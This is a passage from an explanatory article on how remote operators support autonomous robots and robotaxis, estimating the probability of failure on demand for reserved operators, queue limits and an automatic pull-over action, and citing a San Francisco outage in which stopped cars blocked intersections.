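A company can protect urgent requests by reserving an operator for them. In the fleet with 500 dangerous demands a year, an operator who spends 10 minutes on each is busy about 1% of the time. If the demands are independent, the chance of finding that operator busy is also about 1%, and the PFD is 0.06. The operator would have little to do, so the company would need to fill the time with drills or work that can stop at once. Somebody would also have to cover breaks. One reserved operator is still not enough when ten batteries overheat in the same fire. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told the Cyprus Mail that the government should require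 backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

A second measure is to limit the number of waiting requests. When the limit is reached, the company stops sending robots out and tells those already working to finish or park. In the invented example with five operators, a new request that finds two others waiting will wait 1.2 minutes on average, which is already too long. But at the normal rate of 90 requests an hour, a limit of two would be reached about 8.5% of the time, and managers would soon raise it or switch it off. A limit of eight would be reached only 0.4% of the time. It would be too late to help the requests already waiting, but it would keep the queue from growing for hours as it did in San Francisco.

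This works only if the robots have somewhere safe to stop. During the outage, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves to avoid adding to the congestion. If the order to park comes after the streets are blocked, the cars may not be able to reach the kerb.

The most reliable measure is an automatic action that starts when the spare time runs out. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars go to a "minimal risk condition", typically by pulling off the road, if they can't reach an operator in time. Suppose such an action fails one time in ten and does not need the network. The invented team's figures become:

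| Situation | PFD without the automatic action | PFD with it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 operators, 90 requests an hour | 0.13 | 0.054 |
| 5 operators, 135 requests an hour | 0.61 | 0.080 |
| Burst in which nobody answers in time | 1 | 0.10 |

The function now reaches 0.1 even when every operator is busy. But by the reasoning used for plant trips, the credit of 0.1 belongs to the automatic action, because the robot would achieve it with no operators. The operators improve the result somewhat, but they mainly get the robots moving again.

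The company also has to check what happens when many robots take the automatic action together. An agent can clear one car stopped in an intersection in a few minutes, so it is only a nuisance. On the night of the outage, according to CBS News, there were 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections, some allegedly in the way of emergency vehicles. Stopping was meant to be the safe response to doubt, and it may have been for any one car. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor quoted in the same report, said the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection. A robot needs the operator much less urgently if it moves out of the road, doorway or aisle before waiting for an answer.
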